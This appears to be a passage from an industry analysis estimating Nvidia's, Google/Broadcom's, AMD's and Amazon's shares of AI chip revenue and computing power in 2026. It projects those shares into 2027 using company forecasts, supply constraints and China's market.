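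The best new figure for 2026 comes from *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, in which Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65% in one quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average TPU went from roughly 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. The new average is above the v7's rating, which suggests that the shipments already included a faster chip. Broadcom began production shipments of the newer TPU 8i that quarter, according to CRN.

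The "third quarter" probably means Broadcom's fiscal third quarter, from May to early August, since the estimate came out on November 4, before Broadcom had reported on any later period. The revenue also fits, because 800,000 chips at $12,000 each come to $9.6 billion, or 79% of Broadcom's XPU revenue for those months. HSBC had expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026.

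Nvidia's shipments for the same months have to come from revenue. The company had not yet booked any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July, as Epoch AI points out, so treating the whole $71.4 billion of estimated compute revenue as B300 sales is a reasonable shortcut:

$71.4 billion ÷ $43,000 = 1.66 million GPUs

1.66 million × 2.53 = 4.2 million H100-equivalents

AMD's estimated $2.7 billion pays for about 100,000 MI355Xs. Amazon's entry is a placeholder that assumes deliveries continued at the pace of late 2025.

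| Supplier | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of new computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.66 million | 4.2 million | 63% |
| Google | 0.80 million | 2.0 million | 30% |
| AMD | 0.10 million | 0.25 million | 4% |
| Amazon (placeholder) | 0.33 million | 0.22 million | 3% |

Nvidia's share of new computing power was about 63%, compared with 82% of revenue in the same months. The average TPU now has nearly the same peak speed as a Blackwell, so Nvidia has about two thirds of the combined Nvidia and Google total whether one counts chips or computing power.

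The price is again the main source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's price range for the B300 dates from 2025 and puts Nvidia's share between 60 and 66%. If the model still undercounts Blackwell chips as much as it did in October 2025, the share is 67%.

Growth in the whole market also suggests that Nvidia's 63% share may be a little low. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Without Huawei, the 2025 quarter above came to 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and ten months of growth at that rate would take it to 7.7 million. The 2026 table adds up to 6.7 million, which is 1 million less. Growth may have slowed, or the table may be missing some of Nvidia's computing power. If the whole gap were Nvidia's, its share would be 68%.

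### Does peak speed rank the suppliers correctly?

Training runs fairly close to a chip's peak speed. In inference, the chip often waits for data from memory, so memory speed and size also matter. Poor software can waste capacity in both training and inference.

H100-equivalents measure peak speed and leave out memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, yet both count as one H100-equivalent. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200 and gets the same rating. Chinese customers paid about half the price of an H100 for the H20, which has roughly a seventh of the H100's peak speed, and analysts estimate that they bought about a million H20s in 2024. Export controls left them few alternatives, so the price is an imperfect measure of the chip's value, but they were very likely paying for more than peak speed.

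The choice of 8-bit arithmetic is a smaller problem. Most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so the ratios between them don't change. The exceptions occur when a supplier adds a format that its earlier chips lacked. According to Google Cloud, the built-in 4-bit arithmetic in Google's TPU 8t doubles the throughput of its main calculating unit, but an 8-bit rating doesn't include that gain.

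In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on the new index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Recent chips evidently improved more in inference performance than in peak speed.

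That growth figure covers all suppliers together, so it does not show whether the index is biased toward Nvidia or Google. For Google to overtake Nvidia in installed capacity, each TPU H100-equivalent would have to do 3.6 times as much inference as one of Nvidia's (65 ÷ 18), or about 2.1 times as much among chips sold in mid-2026. Broadcom's Hock Tan rates the TPU 8i as at least comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU, but Broadcom sells the TPU, and being comparable to Rubin is well short of a twofold advantage per unit of peak speed.

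Nvidia's first place therefore looks safe under any plausible weighting, and Google's second place nearly as safe. The order below them is much less certain, because Amazon and AMD were within 10% of each other in the 2025 quarter and a modest change in the weights could put AMD third. H100-equivalents, for example, don't count the extra memory that AMD's MI325X has over the MI300X.

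## Projecting the split between Nvidia, AMD and custom chips

A projection starts with what each supplier expects to sell. The estimator then checks whether TSMC and the memory makers can supply that much hardware and whether buyers can install it, and decides whether to include China in the total.

### What the suppliers expect to sell

In August 2026, Nvidia gave its first forecast for a full year ahead, telling investors that revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028). That implied $690 to $700 billion, over $100 billion more than analysts had expected, according to Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called the forecast conservative. Nvidia raised it in November, and on December 1 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, put growth at about 75%, according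 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Expected fiscal 2027 revenue has also risen, so the new forecast implies roughly $740 billion for fiscal 2028.

Broadcom expects AI revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, CRN reports. Earlier in 2026, its figure for 2027 was more than $100 billion.

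In November 2025, AMD set a target of $100 billion in annual data center revenue by 2030, including server processors. Its data center revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it would need to grow about 39% a year to reach the target. Nvidia and Broadcom both plan to grow much faster than that in 2027, so AMD could be on course for its target and still lose share.

TrendForce forecasts that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, with growth of 44.6% for custom chips and 16.1% for merchant GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. Those growth rates imply that custom chips had a share of about 24% in 2025, so they would gain about four points in a year.

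### Whether the supply exists

Nvidia has about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging for 2026 (595,000 wafers), Broadcom 15% (150,000) and AMD 11% (105,000), according to Tom's Hardware. The total is therefore about 990,000 wafers. If wafers had to grow in line with revenue, next year's targets would take about 1.6 million:

595,000 × 1.75 + 150,000 × 2 + 105,000 × 1.39 + 140,000 for everyone else = 1.63 million

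TSMC aimed to reach a packaging capacity of 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, or about 1.5 million a year. Meeting the targets would take less than 10% more than that. Expansion in 2027 or higher prices per chip would narrow the gap, so packaging capacity does not rule the targets out.

Memory is a tighter constraint. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and supply would limit sales at least until the end of fiscal 2028. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the July quarter, partly because memory had become more expensive. They reached $390 billion by late October. At the 72 to 73% gross margin Nvidia expects for fiscal 2028, the goods behind $740 billion in revenue would cost about $200 billion to produce, so the commitments cover nearly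 two years of production at that rate.

A memory shortage can also leave Broadcom's customers with XPUs they cannot yet use.

### Whether buyers can install it

Hock Tan told analysts that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips than it forecasts, but that he doubted customers could deploy the extra ones on time. One reason is that securing land, power and a building shell often takes two or three years, as Jensen Huang said on Nvidia's August call.

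Kress expects the five largest hyperscalers to raise capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%. Nvidia and Broadcom both plan to grow faster than that. For both to meet their targets, chips must take a larger share of those budgets or other buyers must spend faster. Some of that faster spending is coming from neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from 3 a year earlier.

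### Do the targets imply a lower revenue share?

Nvidia's data center revenue for fiscal 2027 should come to about $393 billion. That is the sum of three reported quarters ($75.2 billion, $89.0 billion and $107.6 billion) and an estimated $120.8 billion for the current quarter, which assumes that data centers still make up 92.9% of revenue, forecast by Nvidia at $130 billion. The total includes networking, which has to be subtracted. Kress said that networking and total data center revenue both grew 18% in the July quarter, which supports the earlier assumption that networking kept its 19.7% share. Subtracting that share leaves $315 billion this year, which 75% growth would raise to $552 billion next year.

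XPUs made up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the latest quarter, and that share should also work for 2027 because CEO Hock Tan expects networking to grow just as fast. The AMD projection starts from $2.7 billion a quarter and adds 39%.

| Supplier | Nvidia fiscal 2027, Broadcom fiscal 2026 | Share | Nvidia fiscal 2028, Broadcom fiscal 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (without networking) | $315 billion | 85.6% | $552 billion | 84.8% |
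| Broadcom (XPUs) | $42 billion | 11.5% | $84 billion | 12.9% |
| AMD (Instinct, estimated) | $11 billion | 2.9% | $15 billion | 2.3% |

The companies' own targets take less than a point off Nvidia's share.

Nvidia's shares in the table are somewhat too high. Broadcom's fiscal year starts about three months before Nvidia's, and revenue that doubles every year grows 19% in three months. Adjusting Broadcom's figures for this growth lowers Nvidia's share to 83.8% in the first year and 82.8% in the second, still a fall of only one point. The table also omits Marvell, which Tom's Hardware reports is projecting up to $11 billion of custom AI chip revenue for 2026, nearly three times the placeholder used earlier for a single quarter. Including that amount, and doubling it for 2027, would lower Nvidia's share by another two or three points in each year.

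Nvidia's current quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so any quarterly comparison needs a separate correction for it. Over a normal 13 weeks, the $130 billion forecast would be about $121 billion, only 4% above the October quarter.

Nvidia's share would be much lower only if the forecasts were far off. If Broadcom met its target but Nvidia reached only the $570 billion that analysts expected before August, Nvidia's share would be 81%. For its share to fall to 70% with Nvidia on target, XPU sales would have to reach about $220 billion in fiscal 2027, more than two and a half times what Broadcom's forecast implies. Even if Broadcom doubled again in fiscal 2028 while Nvidia stopped growing, Nvidia would keep about 75%.

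### What the targets imply for computing power

Nvidia's revenue can grow much faster than the data center capacity its systems fill, because newer systems bring in more revenue per gigawatt. Nvidia puts its potential revenue per gigawatt at about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, its newest system. At those rates, $393 billion of Blackwell systems would fill 15.7 gigawatts and next year's $687 billion of Rubin systems would fill 17.2, a 9% increase in capacity filled for a 75% increase in revenue.

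Tan expects Broadcom to ship about $350 billion of AI chips over two years, which he linked to 30 gigawatts of capacity. At that rate of $11.7 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom's AI revenue would correspond to 5.0 gigawatts in fiscal 2026 and 9.8 in fiscal 2027. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined new capacity would fall from 76% to 64%.

These numbers are rough. Nvidia's $40 billion includes processors, networking and add-on inference chips, and a customer who buys fewer of those gets more gigawatts for the same money. The chip generations will also overlap more than the calculation assumes. Vera Rubin already brought in $20 billion in the October quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), and Nvidia will still sell some Blackwells in fiscal 2028. If Blackwells make up a quarter of that year's revenue, Nvidia's share of capacity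 is 67%.

Gigawatts measure electricity, so the last step depends on how much computing each new chip gets from it. Nvidia had about 63% of new computing power in mid-2026. Suppose a year of growth at the targeted rates, with Amazon's small contribution unchanged:

- If the price of an H100-equivalent falls equally fast at Nvidia and Google, Nvidia's share slips to 62%.
- If computing power per gigawatt improves equally fast at both, it drops to 50%.

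Nvidia advertises 30 times more throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin than for Grace Blackwell Ultra. That figure is surely for a favorable workload, but Nvidia would keep more than 50% of computing power if its efficiency improved even modestly more than that of the new TPUs. A share between 50% and 60% seems the best guess for 2027. Nvidia's share of computing power could easily fall several points in a year when its revenue share hardly changes.

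### The case for erosion

Broadcom's growth depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. It plans to supply Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPUs this year, 5 in 2027 and perhaps another 10 in 2028. It has also begun shipping Jalapeno, OpenAI's first custom accelerator. OpenAI is due to receive 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, and more than 5 gigawatts are expected from Jalapeno and its successor. At $11.7 billion per gigawatt, the two companies' 2027 orders would be worth about $74 billion, or 64% of Broadcom's AI revenue target.

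Cloud giants used to make custom chips for themselves. Now AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not traditional hyperscalers, can order them and get help with financing. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts for the two developers by the end of 2028, and closed the first $35 billion in June.

The main appeal of custom chips is lower cost. Tan says Jalapeno runs OpenAI's largest models at half the cost of a GPU. Google claims that an Ironwood TPU costs it about 44% less to own and run than a GB200 server. Both have a stake in these comparisons. SemiAnalysis, which sells neither chip, estimates that TPUs sustain roughly 90% of their peak speed on the type of model behind most chatbots, against 70 to 80% for GPUs. Adjusting for that difference would lower Nvidia's mid-2026 share of computing power from 63% to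 59%.

### The case against

Nvidia is best protected from competition in the half of its business that comes from customers other than hyperscalers. In the October quarter, these other data center customers brought in $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Huang argues that most of them, from neoclouds to national AI projects, have neither the skill nor the wish to design chips and want a complete system. His argument has some merit, but the two groups of customers overlap. Kress said that hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own, so some of the demand from neoclouds comes from companies with custom chips.

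Hyperscalers are also still ordering Nvidia GPUs. Amazon Web Services will deploy another 2 million over about two years, or about 250,000 a quarter. Even if these are no faster than the B300, they would add about 630,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, nearly three times what Amazon was adding in Trainium2 chips in late 2025, though Trainium3 will narrow that gap.

Huang also stresses that many XPUs do only inference, for one cloud or one service, while an Nvidia system can train one model, run another and later be rented to somebody else. CUDA makes this possible, and lenders care about it because they can find another customer if the first one fails. This flexibility is probably a stronger argument for Nvidia than its yearly release of new designs, since Google and Broadcom now keep a similar pace with the TPU and Meta plans a new MTIA chip roughly every six months.

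A bust in AI funding would hurt Nvidia, but it would hurt custom chips proportionally more. Kress expects AI labs that need Nvidia's financial support to account for about a quarter of its business next year. If Nvidia lost that quarter and Broadcom lost its Anthropic and OpenAI orders at the same time, Nvidia would lose far more revenue in dollars than Broadcom, but its share would rise to about 90%.

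### How an earlier forecast fared

In November 2025, Nvidia said it could see $500 billion of sales ahead for its most advanced chips, which Fortune (2025) described as spending over the next 14 months. By that timeline, Nvidia is falling short, since its data center revenue from November 2025 to January 2027 should total about $454 billion.

But Kress's $500 billion counted Blackwell and Rubin revenue from an earlier date, the start of 2025, through the end of 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia's total revenue in the last three quarters of fiscal 2026 was about $172 billion, including the $68.1 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the final quarter. About 90% of that total, or $155 billion, came from data centers. Adding the $393 billion for fiscal 2027 gives nearly $550 billion. This sum includes January 2027 and some older Hopper chips, but it leaves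 out Blackwell sales from early 2025, so the forecast almost certainly proved too low.

Nvidia's shorter-term forecasts have also been too low. It expected $108 billion in revenue for the October quarter and took in $115.8 billion. If a supplier usually beats its forecasts, projections based on them will tend to understate its revenue. But Broadcom has been raising its forecasts too, and the projected share will be wrong only to the extent that one company beats its forecasts by more than the other.

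### China as a separate market

The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share of China's accelerator market at 66% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and expected 8% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The 2025 figure is well below the 55% of units counted earlier, so Bernstein may have measured something else. By May 2026 Huang was calling Nvidia's share zero. That was only slightly too low for the following months, because licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the July quarter. At $25,000 each, those sales would be fewer than 36,000 chips.

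US export controls pushed Nvidia out of China, and Beijing has encouraged buyers to choose domestic chips. TrendForce expects Chinese makers to supply 90% of the market, with shipments of their high-end chips growing more than 83% in 2026. Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators of all kinds in 2025 and is aiming for 600,000 of its Ascend 910C alone, although only about 20% of the 910Cs it manufactures reportedly work. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, plans to make 500,000 chips, more than four times the roughly 116,000 it shipped in 2025, though Tom's Hardware describes the plan as tripling its output.

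Chinese makers could reach the projected 90% share without China getting more chips. They shipped about 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, and growth of 83% would bring that to 3.0 million. If that were 90% of the market, the total would be 3.4 million, down from 4 million in 2025. Chinese makers' share would double largely because Nvidia was no longer supplying the 2.2 million chips it sold there in 2025.

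Adding those 3.0 million chips to the world total would cut Nvidia's mid-2026 revenue share from 82% to 70% and its share of computing power from 63% to 59%, assuming each chip matches the 2025 average for Huawei's chips, about $19,000 and 0.65 H100-equivalents. Those are low estimates for Nvidia, since many of the other Chinese chips are probably cheaper and slower than Huawei's. Even so, including China changes Nvidia's revenue share far more than a year of growth at Broadcom does.

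Nvidia's forecasts assume no data center compute sales in China, so renewed access would add to its sales, and losing the last H200 licenses would not lower the forecast.

Smuggling changes Nvidia's regional shares but not its world share, because Nvidia has already booked each smuggled chip as a sale to a buyer somewhere else. Adding an estimate of smuggling to its reported sales would count those chips twice. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, but if 200,000 smuggled GPUs reached a Chinese market of 3.4 million in which Nvidia officially held 8%, its true share there would be about 13%, and its reported share outside China would be overstated.

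Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes as a gap in the export rules. Those chips count as sales outside China even though the demand for them is Chinese. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and could reduce sales included in Nvidia's forecast. Twelve days later, Kress reaffirmed the 75% growth outlook and said that demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia apparently expects other customers to take any chips that Chinese renters give up.
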